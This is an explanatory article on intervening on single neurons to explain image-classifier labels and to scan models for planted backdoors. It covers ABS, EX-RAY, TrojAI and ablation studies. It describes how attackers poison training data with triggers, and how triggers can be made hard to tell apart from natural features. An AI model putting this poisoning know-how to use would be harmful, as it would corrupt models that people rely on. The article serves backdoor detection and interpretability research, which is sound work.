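# Intervening on single neurons to explain classifier outputs and detect backdoors

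## What does it mean to intervene on one neuron, and what counts as a backdoor?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "deer". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of small units called neurons. The network's settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Because no programmer chose the weights, nobody can simply read them to learn why a picture got its label. To investigate, a researcher can set a single neuron to a chosen value, leave its neighbours alone, and see which labels' scores rise or fall. These experiments help explain ordinary predictions, and since 2019 researchers have also used them to search for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone planted in a model and that appear only when an input contains a particular pattern.

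### Changing one activation

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest logit. Most of the image work described here uses convolutional networks, which slide each small filter across the whole picture to produce a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. Papers on backdoors often use "neuron" for the whole map, so "one neuron" can mean hundreds of activations that change together.

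To intervene, pick a hidden layer and cut the network there. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, write the classifier as

F(x) = h(g(x)),

where x is the input, g is everything up to and including the chosen layer, and h is everything after it. The layer's output g(x) is a list of n activations (a₁, …, aₙ). The experimenter runs x through the network, records this list, replaces one entry aᵢ with a new value v, keeps the other n − 1 entries as recorded, and computes

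h(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, v, aᵢ₊₁, …, aₙ).

Any difference between these logits and the original ones is the effect of the change. Only the chosen layer is held fixed. The layers after it must be free to change, because otherwise the logits would stay the same.

Suppose a layer of a toy network has two neurons, α and β, with activations 2 and 1 on a picture of a deer. In the next layer, γ computes ReLU(α − 3β) and δ computes ReLU(2β). The airplane logit is 2γ and the deer logit is δ. On this picture γ is 0 and δ is 2, so the network outputs "deer". If an experimenter sets α to 5 and holds β at 1, γ rises to 2, the airplane logit rises to 4, and the label changes to "airplane". If the experimenter raises α only to 3, γ stays at 0 and neither logit changes, so a small change to a neuron's activation can fail to reveal its influence.

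Recording activations without changing them gives weaker evidence than intervening. A neuron that is active on nearly every airplane picture may be responding to blue sky, and h may not use it to compute the airplane logit. The recorded activations would be the same either way. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in language models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government programme on backdoors. Their team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's recorded activations, to tell whether a backdoor was at work. Some probes did well even on the numbers entering the first layer, before the network had computed anything. They had probably only learned to detect the pattern that triggers the backdoor. When the team added the last word of that pattern to the harmless texts as a decoy, the probes at the input did no better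 than guessing. An intervention avoids this problem because the input and the rest of the layer are the same in both runs and only v differs.

There are several ways to choose the value v. *Stimulation* sets the neuron to a series of values, some well above the recorded one, to find out how the neuron could affect the labels. *Ablation* switches the neuron off to find out what it was contributing. "Off" can mean zero or the neuron's average over many inputs, and the two can give different results. If a neuron is near 20 on every input, fixing it at its average changes almost nothing, but setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on. *Copying* uses the neuron's value on a different input x′, for instance by moving an activation from the run on an airplane into the run on a deer. This shows whether the neuron carries some of the difference between the two pictures.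 EX-RAY (Liu et al.) copies the values of whole groups of neurons this way, and sometimes blends the old and new values.

All of these test h. They don't show whether any picture could make g produce the altered list. Often none could, because neurons in the same layer tend to respond to the same parts of an image and cannot change separately. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which brought stimulation to backdoor scanning, calls this confounding. It treats a neuron that flips labels under stimulation only as a possible sign of a backdoor until a change to the picture itself is found that has the same effect.

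### How a backdoor gets in

One model in the ABS work is a 19-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The network classifies ordinary pictures normally, but it labels any picture stamped with a yellow rectangle as "airplane". The rectangle is the *trigger*, "airplane" is the *target label*, and the whole arrangement is called a *backdoor* or trojan.

Attackers usually build a backdoor by *data poisoning*, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces the method to a 2017 attack called BadNets. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training pictures, changes their labels to the target and mixes them in with the rest. Typically the unstamped originals stay in the set with their true labels. The trigger is then the only difference between a frog picture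 labelled "frog" and the same picture labelled "airplane", so ordinary training teaches the model to treat the trigger as strong evidence for "airplane". In ABS, Liu and colleagues poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data for most of their triggers.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set two conditions for a working backdoor. The model must be about as accurate on clean test pictures as an untouched one, or the buyer will notice. It must also have a high *attack success rate*, which is the share of test pictures from classes other than the target that get the target label once the trigger is added. Pictures from the target class are excluded because a correct model would give them that label even without a backdoor.

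The survey also covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can add pictures to the training set but cannot control their labels. In some of the ABS models, the trigger is an Instagram filter instead of a patch. The filter yellows the picture and raises its contrast, so the change to each pixel depends on the picture, and there is no fixed shape to find.

The rectangle is a *universal* trigger because it works on pictures of every class. Other triggers cause misclassification only in pictures of one *victim class*. NIST's web page for the TrojAI programme gives the example of adding a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". A self-driving car that used the resulting model might run a stop sign because somebody had put a sticky note on it. The TrojAI team also stamped each trigger on pictures of other classes and left their labels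 correct, so that the model would not learn to respond to the patch alone. Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that work only at one place in the picture, or only in one colour.

If a trigger is universal, an experimenter can start from any picture and expect the same effect. ABS relies on this. It assumes that each target label has one trigger that works on every picture, and it needs only one clean picture per class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, an experimenter who starts from a picture of another sign may see no effect. EX-RAY does not assume a universal trigger and looks for any backdoor that causes one particular class to be classified as another.

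### Links that nobody planted

Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers. Some models that nobody tampered with respond to antlers so strongly that stamping an antler-like pattern on pictures of other things makes the models classify most of those pictures as deer. Antlers are a *class feature*. They are a good sign of a deer, and a classifier that ignored them would be worse.

Suppose many of the horse pictures in a training set came from one photo agency and carry its watermark. The watermark predicts "horse" very well within that set but has nothing to do with being a horse. This is a *spurious correlation*. Reese and colleagues mention cows, which a model may associate with the grass they usually stand on. They also imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An adversary who knew this could build a soccer field on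 a military base to make the model classify the base as a school, without touching the model or its data.

Adding the yellow rectangle, the antlers or the watermark to a picture of a truck may change the label in much the same way each time. Each model may also contain a neuron that has the same effect when its activation is raised far enough, without any change to the picture. The three cases differ in how the model came to link the feature to the label. Somebody put the rectangle into the training data on purpose, antlers are a real feature of deer, and the watermark got in by accident when the data was collected. A scanner usually has only the trained model and a handful of clean pictures, and must infer this history from them.

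Attackers can make a backdoor even harder to distinguish from an ordinary feature by choosing a trigger that already exists in the world. The *TrojAI* page of IARPA, the research agency that ran the programme, describes a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to label anyone with a military patch a civilian. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the attacker may not need to alter the data at all. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a tennis ball already works as a trigger. The paper claims more generally that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the data, triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there.

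The central question is whether tests on single neurons can distinguish a planted backdoor from a strong class feature or a spurious correlation, since all three can push any input towards one label. The indistinguishability claim is about training data, but the problem should be even harder for a scanner, which seldom has access to that data. If the tests do succeed, attackers' triggers must tend to differ from natural ones in some way that is detectable inside the model. Perhaps attackers' triggers work on every class, act through one neuron that changes independently of the others, or consist of features other than those that normally separate the victim class from the target class. Each of these is an empirical assumption about attacks that a determined attacker can try to violate.

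Someone who wants to fool the deer classifier can use antlers whether or not anybody planted them as a trigger. Reese and colleagues grant that such weaknesses can be exploited, but prefer to call them "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. The argument for distinguishing planted backdoors from natural ones is mainly that they call for different responses. In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues argue that a sabotaged model is malicious and should not be used, whereas some confusion between similar classes is inevitable and not the fault of the model's maker. They add that natural backdoors between dissimilar classes point to a fault in the dataset, which better data can mitigate. A scanner that flagged every strong feature would flag many models that nobody had tampered with.

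### From brain stimulation to TrojAI

The term "stimulation" comes from medicine. Since the 19th century, researchers have applied electrical currents of varying strength to human and animal brains and observed the effects, such as pleasure or aversion. In 2019, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) applied the idea to artificial neural networks. The experiment is much better controlled there, because the researcher can hold every other neuron in the layer fixed and repeat the same run as often as needed.

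TrojAI has been the main testing ground for such scanners. It is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA presented it to possible contractors in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added the task of removing backdoors as well as finding them. The programme's final report came out in January 2026.

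In most rounds the testers, including NIST, trained a batch of models, planted backdoors in about half, and asked competing teams for software that could detect which models were poisoned. The answers for the test models stayed hidden, and scores appeared on a public leaderboard. The testers produced 19,264 models over the whole programme. The early rounds used image classifiers, with made-up traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and later rounds covered text, malware detection, game-playing agents and large language models. The Purdue University group behind ABS and EX-RAY competed, so some of the evidence on those methods comes from models the group did not build.

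The testers also had to make sure that detectors were finding backdoors rather than poor training, since either can make a network keep getting one class wrong. Nearly any network is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to cause a mistake, and an adversarial patch behaves much like a trigger. The testers therefore trained their models to be as accurate and as resistant to such attacks as was reasonable, but false positives were still a major problem. "Clean" in TrojAI meant that the testers had planted no backdoor, so they marked a detector wrong if it flagged a clean model for a strong natural feature, even if that feature worked well as a trigger.

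## What happens to a label's score when one neuron is turned up?

ABS sweeps one neuron's activation through a range of values while holding the rest of its layer at the activations recorded on a clean image, and computes every label's logit at each step. Plotting one label's logit against the neuron's activation gives a curve that Liu and colleagues call the *neuron stimulation function*, or NSF. Each combination of neuron, label and starting image has its own curve. In a ReLU network, each curve is made of connected straight segments, which can be worked out by hand if the network is very small.

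### A worked example

Take an invented network that sorts pictures into airplanes and cars. One of its layers has two neurons, a and b, which feed two neurons in the next layer:

p = relu(0.1a + 0.2b − 1)

q = relu(0.1a − 4)

The logits for airplane (A) and car (C) are

A = p − 2q + 1

C = 3q

On one airplane picture, a is 20 and b is 5. That makes p equal to 2 and q equal to 0, so A = 3, C = 0, and the network outputs "airplane". Now hold b at 5 and sweep a upwards from zero. With b at 5, the terms 0.2b and −1 cancel, so p is simply 0.1a. While a is below 40, q stays at 0, which gives A = 0.1a + 1 and C = 0. At 40, q switches on, and from there

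A = 9 − 0.1a

C = 0.3a − 12

Increasing a therefore raises the "airplane" logit at first, to a maximum of 5 at a = 40, and then lowers it. The "car" logit overtakes it at a = 52.5, and at a = 70 the network outputs "car", with a logit of 9 compared with 2 for "airplane".

For another airplane picture, b is 25, which adds 4 to the airplane logit at every value of a. The car logit doesn't depend on b, so a has to be larger for the car logit to equal the airplane logit.

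| a | A when b = 5 | A when b = 25 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 52.5 | 3.75 | 7.75 | 3.75 |
| 62.5 | 2.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 70 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The crossing still occurs, but at a = 62.5 instead of 52.5. For any b of 5 or more, it occurs at a = 50 + b/2, so a large enough value of a always outweighs b's effect in favour of "airplane".

### Where the turn points come from

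The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Let x be the activation of the stimulated neuron. A neuron in the next layer receives x multiplied by some weight w, plus contributions from the rest of the stimulated neuron's layer, plus its own constant. Only x changes during the sweep, so everything else adds up to a fixed number c, and the neuron outputs

f(x) = relu(wx + c)

This is zero on one side of x = −c/w and a sloping line on the other. Liu and colleagues use the term *turn point* for a value of x where the slope changes. In the example, the turn point of q is at 40 for any b. The turn point of p is at 10 − 2b, which is zero when b is 5, so the sweep never shows it.

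A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of several of these functions. Between two neighbouring turn points, each function is a straight line, so their sum is too. The neuron then applies ReLU, which sets the sum to zero wherever it is negative, and this can create one new turn point in each interval. Suppose the invented network had another layer, with a neuron that computed relu(A − 4). With b at 5, A rises above 4 when a is 30 and falls back below it when a is 50. The new neuron would have turn points at 30, 40 and 50, while A has only the one at 40.

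Repeating this layer by layer gives the exact curve for every logit. ReLU has no jumps, so the curves have none either. Convolutions and the additions that join the branches of a residual network (ResNet) are weighted sums, so they keep straight pieces straight. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, can add a turn point wherever a different value becomes the largest. If "neuron" means a whole feature map and the experimenter sets all its activations to the same value x, the curves still consist of straight pieces.

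### How many turn points there can be

If every layer has N neurons, the first layer after the stimulated one can produce N turn points, which divide the sweep into N + 1 intervals. Each of the N neurons in the next layer can add a turn point in each interval, for a total of about N². After k layers, the number can grow as N^k. With four layers of 100 neurons, that is 100 million turn points.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) shows that such growth can occur, using an example with four ReLU neurons in each layer. The outputs of the first layer combine into a zigzag with four straight pieces. The next layer applies the same zigzag to the result, which breaks each piece into four, so after L layers the output has 4^L pieces.

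Trained classifiers are unlikely to produce such extreme zigzags. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that in a network with random starting weights, the number of straight pieces along a line through the input space grows, on average, only in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick also counted the pieces while training small networks to read handwritten digits, and the count stayed within a small multiple of the number of neurons. Extreme zigzags need finely balanced weights, and adding a little random noise to the weights removes most of them. These results should also apply to stimulation, because the part of the classifier after the chosen layer is itself a ReLU network, and sweeping one activation moves along a straight line through that network's input space.

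Computing a single curve exactly is therefore practical. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm that follows a line through a network one layer at a time and finds all its turn points. It often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, because most ReLU units stay on or stay off along the whole line. But a scanner has to repeat the calculation for every neuron and every starting picture. At one second per sweep, 10,000 neurons and ten pictures would take about 28 hours. Liu and colleagues implemented an exact version of stimulation and found that it took hours on a complex model such as a ResNet, so ABS uses samples instead.

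### Sampling the curve

The sampled version sets the neuron to a series of values and, for each one, runs only the layers after it. ABS requires a choice of range and spacing for these values.

The range is easier to choose because every curve is a straight line beyond its last turn point. ABS starts from the recorded activation and samples in both directions. Going up, it increases the activation until the slopes of all the labels' curves have stayed the same for several samples, then takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that they don't change again before stopping. Going down, it checks evenly spaced samples as far as zero, since a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative value.

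ABS sets the spacing of its samples by checking three neighbouring samples at a time. If they don't lie on a straight line on some label's curve, there must be a turn point among them, and ABS takes extra samples there. For example, if a sweep of the invented network samples the neuron at 20, 40 and 60, the car logits are 0, 0 and 6, so ABS would take more samples between 20 and 60.

This check fails if a narrow spike lies entirely between two samples. If the car logit shot up at 66 and was back down by 74, the samples at 40, 60 and 80 might still lie on a straight line. ABS reduces the risk by sampling different labels at different points. The neurons that cause a spike in one label's curve often bend the other labels' curves too. If ABS samples the airplane curve at 50, 70 and 90, a dip at 70 will make it take extra samples, which will expose the spike in the car curve.

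ABS can still miss a spike, partly because it accepts slopes that are only roughly equal. Sotoudeh and Thakur found an example of what sampling can overlook in a network that recommends turns to keep aircraft from colliding. As they varied the distance to the other aircraft, evenly spaced samples gave "weak left" throughout one range of distances, but the exact calculation found a region of "strong left" inside it. Their sampling had none of ABS's extra checks. A backdoor should also be easier to find than such a region. A trigger probably won't push a neuron to exactly the same value on every picture, so a reliable attack has to work over a range of activations wide enough to cover that variation.

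With one picture per label, ABS's stimulation step took between 35 and 270 seconds on CIFAR-10 models, 72 minutes on an ImageNet model, and five hours on a face-recognition model with 2,622 labels. Eiermann (2024) tried to save time in *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction* by grouping neurons that behave alike and stimulating one from each group. This was faster on only one of the traffic-sign models in the experiment, although detection was at least as good as with ordinary ABS on all of them.

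### Choosing the suspects

ABS reduces each neuron's curves to a single score, in three steps.

1. For each label, take every picture that belongs to a different label. Find the highest point of the label's curve on that picture and subtract the logit that the label had before stimulation. The difference is the label's rise.
2. Keep only the smallest rise for each label over all those pictures.
3. Subtract the second-largest of these numbers from the largest. The result is the neuron's score.

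In symbols, if Z(v) is the logit of label ℓ when the neuron's activation is v, and v₀ is the recorded activation, then

rise(ℓ) = min over pictures not labelled ℓ of [max over v of Z(v) − Z(v₀)]

score = largest rise − second-largest rise

A larger invented network also has the labels bird (B) and deer (D). Three of its neurons, r, s and t, each affect the car logit more than any other logit.

| Neuron | Rise of C on pictures of A, B and D | Smallest rise of C | Smallest rise of the next label | Score |
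|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 12, 11, 15 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| s | 14, 3, 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| t | 13, 16, 14 | 13 | 12 (B) | 1 |

Neuron r is the most likely backdoor neuron, since it raises the score for "car" on every picture and hardly raises any other label's score. Neuron s raises "car" a lot on two pictures but only a little on the picture of the bird. If ABS averaged the rises across pictures, s would get 10 for "car" and look almost as suspicious as r. Neuron t raises "car" more than r does, but it raises "bird" nearly as much, so it probably responds to something the two classes share.

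Liu and colleagues saw neurons like s and t in real models. In a CIFAR-10 model, one ordinary neuron raised the score of label 0, as a compromised neuron did, but it also raised the score of label 7 by a similar amount. The researchers suggest that the two labels share a feature. These labels are airplane and horse in the dataset's usual numbering, so the shared feature is hard to guess. Another ordinary neuron raised a label's score a lot on one picture but only slightly on another.

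The rule has three weaknesses. It ranks neurons against each other, so some neuron comes top even in a clean model. It also measures how far a label's score rises without checking whether that label ends up with the highest score. A neuron that lifts "car" from −20 to −8 is credited with a rise of 12, even if "airplane" still scores far higher. Finally, if the last piece of a curve slopes upwards, the curve has no highest point, so the measured rise depends on where the sweep stops. In the two-label example, the car logit rises by 9 if the sweep stops at 70 and by 18 if it stops at 100.

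The rule could also reject a backdoor that affected only stop signs, because the rise might be large on the stop sign and small elsewhere. It rejects s for the same reason.

A neuron for a strong, unique class feature, such as antlers, can look just like r and get a high score in a clean model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Neuron a in the two-label example might respond to wheels or to a yellow sticker that an attacker planted. The curves would be identical in either case because they depend only on the layers after a. ABS therefore checks the ten highest-scoring neurons by trying to reconstruct a trigger for each.

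### Why a backdoor should produce such a neuron

Liu and colleagues base the rule on two observations about backdoors. One is that poisoning teaches the model to treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. They infer that one or more hidden neurons will come to represent the trigger, and that these *compromised neurons*, when their activations are in a certain range, will be the main reason the model predicts the target label.

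The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a model can learn a strong feature that depends on a combination of neurons, none of which has much effect alone. ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough, which held for the models in its experiments.

The other observation concerns the shape of the region where the target label wins. Suppose we plot one label's logit as height above a plane whose axes are the activations of neurons α and β. For an ordinary label, the high region is usually a hill, because the label needs a particular combination of activations. A universal trigger has to work whatever else the picture contains, so the high region for the target label should include a ridge that crosses the whole plot. In an illustration from ABS, the ridge lies where α is about 70 and runs through every value of β.

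This is why one picture per label can be enough. Each clean picture gives a starting point in the landscape. If the ridge runs all the way from north to south, a sweep of α from any starting point must cross it, so a second picture of the same class would only show the same peak again.

Real ridges may be less regular. In the two-label example, the edge of the "car" region slants because the crossing depends on b. At a = 70, the network outputs "car" only if b is below 40. If a picture made b very large, a sweep that stopped at 70 would miss the region. Using more pictures helps to show whether a result depends on the choice of picture. The published ABS code comes with one file of 10 CIFAR-10 pictures and another of 50, and Yingqi Liu notes in the instructions that using more pictures can make the results more stable.

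Later research supports the idea of a region that cuts across the whole space, though not always along one neuron. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models using six kinds of attack. They then identified the 3% of neurons in each model's last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. Most pictures with the trigger gave these neurons about the same overall activation, but clean pictures did not. Wang and colleagues describe the triggered pictures as lying on a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space in which some activations are fixed and the rest can vary. The ABS ridge is the special case in which only one activation is fixed.

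A similar result holds for vision transformers, a newer type of image model that splits a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, computed the average difference between activations on pictures with and without the trigger, then added it to the activations of clean pictures at one layer. Across 33 backdoored models, an average of 93.7% of the pictures received the target label. The figure was 67.6% when they changed only the token that the model uses to collect information about the whole picture. The added difference changes many neurons at once, so these experiments support the idea of a crossing region much more than that of a single compromised neuron. Computing the difference also requires the trigger, which is not available to a scanner.

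### What the curve explains about a label

Only the part of a curve near the recorded activation helps to explain why the picture got its label. At the recorded activation of 20, turning neuron a up by one unit adds 0.1 to the airplane logit and doesn't change the car logit, so a is weak evidence for "airplane" on that picture. At 70, the same increase lowers the airplane logit and raises the car logit by 0.3, but this shows how the later layers would respond to an activation that the picture didn't produce.

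Researchers also draw such curves for features that are not single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper plots an image classifier's accuracy on a class, such as "church", against the strength of an intervention on one feature. Accuracy collapsed at different strengths for different classes, which suggests some classes rely on their main feature more than others.

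Stimulating a neuron often pushes activations beyond anything a real picture produces, even though the neuron's new value can be an ordinary one for it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons on all pictures of one class fill a disc of radius r. If the first neuron's value comes from a picture at the disc's rightmost edge and the second's from a picture at the top, each value occurs on a real picture, but the combination lies √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that copying values one coordinate at a time will eventually leave the natural region for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

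Leaving the natural region is sometimes harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. It can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that no ordinary input uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell when an intervention had done this. They added pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on during an intervention. By turning the pathways off, they could identify which interventions depended on them. On a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through an added pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful interventions did, so checking that an altered activation looks normal is not enough to rule out a hidden pathway.

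Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unaltered models, by restricting each later neuron to its range on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside that range. For one kind of intervention on a grammar task in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%. The risk seems to vary a lot with the model and the method.

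Activating a hidden pathway can be useful for a backdoor scanner, because a backdoor is itself a pathway that clean pictures seldom or never use. A scan that stayed within the activations of clean pictures would probably miss it. The scanner must still determine whether some change to a picture could raise the neuron's activation as high as the scan did. Liu and colleagues give an example from a backdoored model that reads handwritten digits. An ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar curves, so both looked suspicious. When the team ran all the inputs through the model, including ones with the trigger, the ordinary neuron never went above 1.8, a level at which its curve showed no effect. The compromised neuron reached 10.4 on an input with the trigger. A real scanner cannot run this test, because it has no triggered inputs.

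## What does switching one neuron off show about a label?

Stimulation tests whether raising one neuron's activation is enough to produce a label, and ablation tests whether switching that neuron off prevents the label. A neuron can pass either test and fail the other.

In the two-label network from the last section, setting neuron a to zero on the first airplane picture lowers the airplane logit from 3 to 1, but the network still outputs "airplane". The label therefore doesn't depend on neuron a, even though a contributed two of the three points. Now suppose a sticker on the picture raises a to 70, so that the network outputs "car". Setting a to zero brings "airplane" back, so the "car" label does depend on neuron a for this picture.

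Switching a neuron off can reveal its role only on inputs that activate it. If a neuron responds only to an attacker's sticker, ablation tests on clean pictures would miss it.

### Two neurons that share a job

Suppose two neurons, a and b, can each be on (1) or off (0). An OR network computes min(1, a + b) from them, and an AND network computes relu(a + b − 1).

| a | b | OR: min(1, a + b) | AND: relu(a + b − 1) |
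|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both neurons in the OR network are on, switching off either one leaves the output at 1, but switching off both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who ablated them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Stimulating them one at a time would show that both matter, because when both are off, switching on either one raises the output to 1.

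In the AND network, by contrast, switching off either neuron when both are on turns off the output. Switching on just one when both are off does not turn it on, so stimulating one neuron at a time would miss them both.

If the output changes, the experimenter knows that the neuron has an effect in that state of the network. An unchanged output is much less informative, because another neuron may produce the same effect or may also be needed. The result also depends on the starting state. If b is already on in the AND network, switching on a gives the full output, so a looks sufficient by itself.

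*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses AND and OR gates to explain why the two kinds of test find different parts of a network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that an automatic search can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the search starts with both AND neurons, a and b, switched off. It switches on a, detects no change in the output, discards a as irrelevant and leaves it on. It then switches on b, the output jumps to 1, and the search attributes the whole change to b. If it had tested b first, it would have attributed the change to a.

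A sufficient neuron may still be only a small part of the explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When the input is unrelated words, restoring that neuron's activation is enough to produce "Prize", because the activation already carries the result of the earlier step. But to produce "Prize" from the original text, the model also needs the early component. A compromised neuron may likewise be only the last in a series of neurons that recognises the trigger.

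### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

In 2018, two groups ablated neurons in image classifiers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

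Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on deer and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues switched off one neuron or feature map at a time and measured how much the network's error on test pictures grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095, which is close to no relationship. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, they also found no sign that selective maps mattered more. They warned that trying to understand networks by studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

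They also switched off increasingly large random sets of neurons. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer neurons were switched off than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures were less affected by switching neurons off than the five that did worst. We should therefore expect that many neurons in a good classifier can be switched off one at a time with little effect on overall accuracy.

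In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, switching off a feature map that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Switching off a map that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the maps in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when switched off.

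Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average. Each class has the same number of test pictures, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that it is a much better guide to the damage in whichever class suffers most. For explaining why a picture got a particular label, the accuracy of that class is more useful than overall accuracy.

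Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the effect, since the largest of 365 changes usually looks large even if they are all noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared neurons with random directions, which are mixtures of many neurons in the layer. Removing a neuron damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. They also took one class at a time and repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal hurt that class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five neurons and more than 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen neurons made a negligible difference.

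Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, connected this kind of damage to things people can recognise in a picture. They compared the regions where each feature map was most active with regions that a separate program had marked as snow, tree, bed and so on. Then they switched off feature maps in another place classifier's last convolutional layer, which has 512. The four maps that mattered most to "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

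| Maps left on | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) | Naming the right one of 365 places (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The experiment tests the effect of removing the 20 maps and, separately, of removing the other 492. The network needs the 20 maps to recognise ski resorts, and they are nearly enough for that on their own, though not for naming places in general. The team chose the maps using training pictures and measured accuracy on other pictures, so the ranking could not have been fitted to the test. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 maps left an average accuracy of 53.0% on the two-way test, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

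An attack changes the same maps that explain ordinary labels. Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The change lowered activation in the maps for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised it in maps for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such pictures, the maps that changed most were those that mattered most to the old and new labels.

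### Comparing with random neurons

Switching off any large group of neurons may harm a network, so researchers often switch off a random group of the same size as a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the chosen group) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model gets 90% of questions right, 80% without a random group and 35% without the chosen group, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

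In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for neurons in an audio model that were active for only a few classes. In recordings of acted speech, they found 22 such neurons shared by the "angry" and "happy" classes. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. As a control, they switched off 22 random neurons, which had smaller, scattered effects.

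Kawamura and colleagues' test on music was harder to interpret. When they switched off 26 neurons that classical music and jazz had in common, the model got better at recognising country and pop. Switching off random neurons had no effect, so the 26 clearly mattered, but a neuron that prefers one class can evidently affect the model's accuracy on another. The team suggests that the model had relied on these neurons too much. Both tests switched off groups of neurons, so they don't show what any one neuron does.

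A group of neurons that matters to a task on average may also miss most of the neurons that matter on a single input. Li and Subramani estimated which 10% of neurons had the most influence on each example, across six tasks and five language models. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example were also selected for at least half of the task's examples. Switching off these recurring neurons still damaged their own task by 27 to 29 points more, on average, than switching off another task's neurons. Explaining why one picture got its label therefore requires an experiment on that picture.

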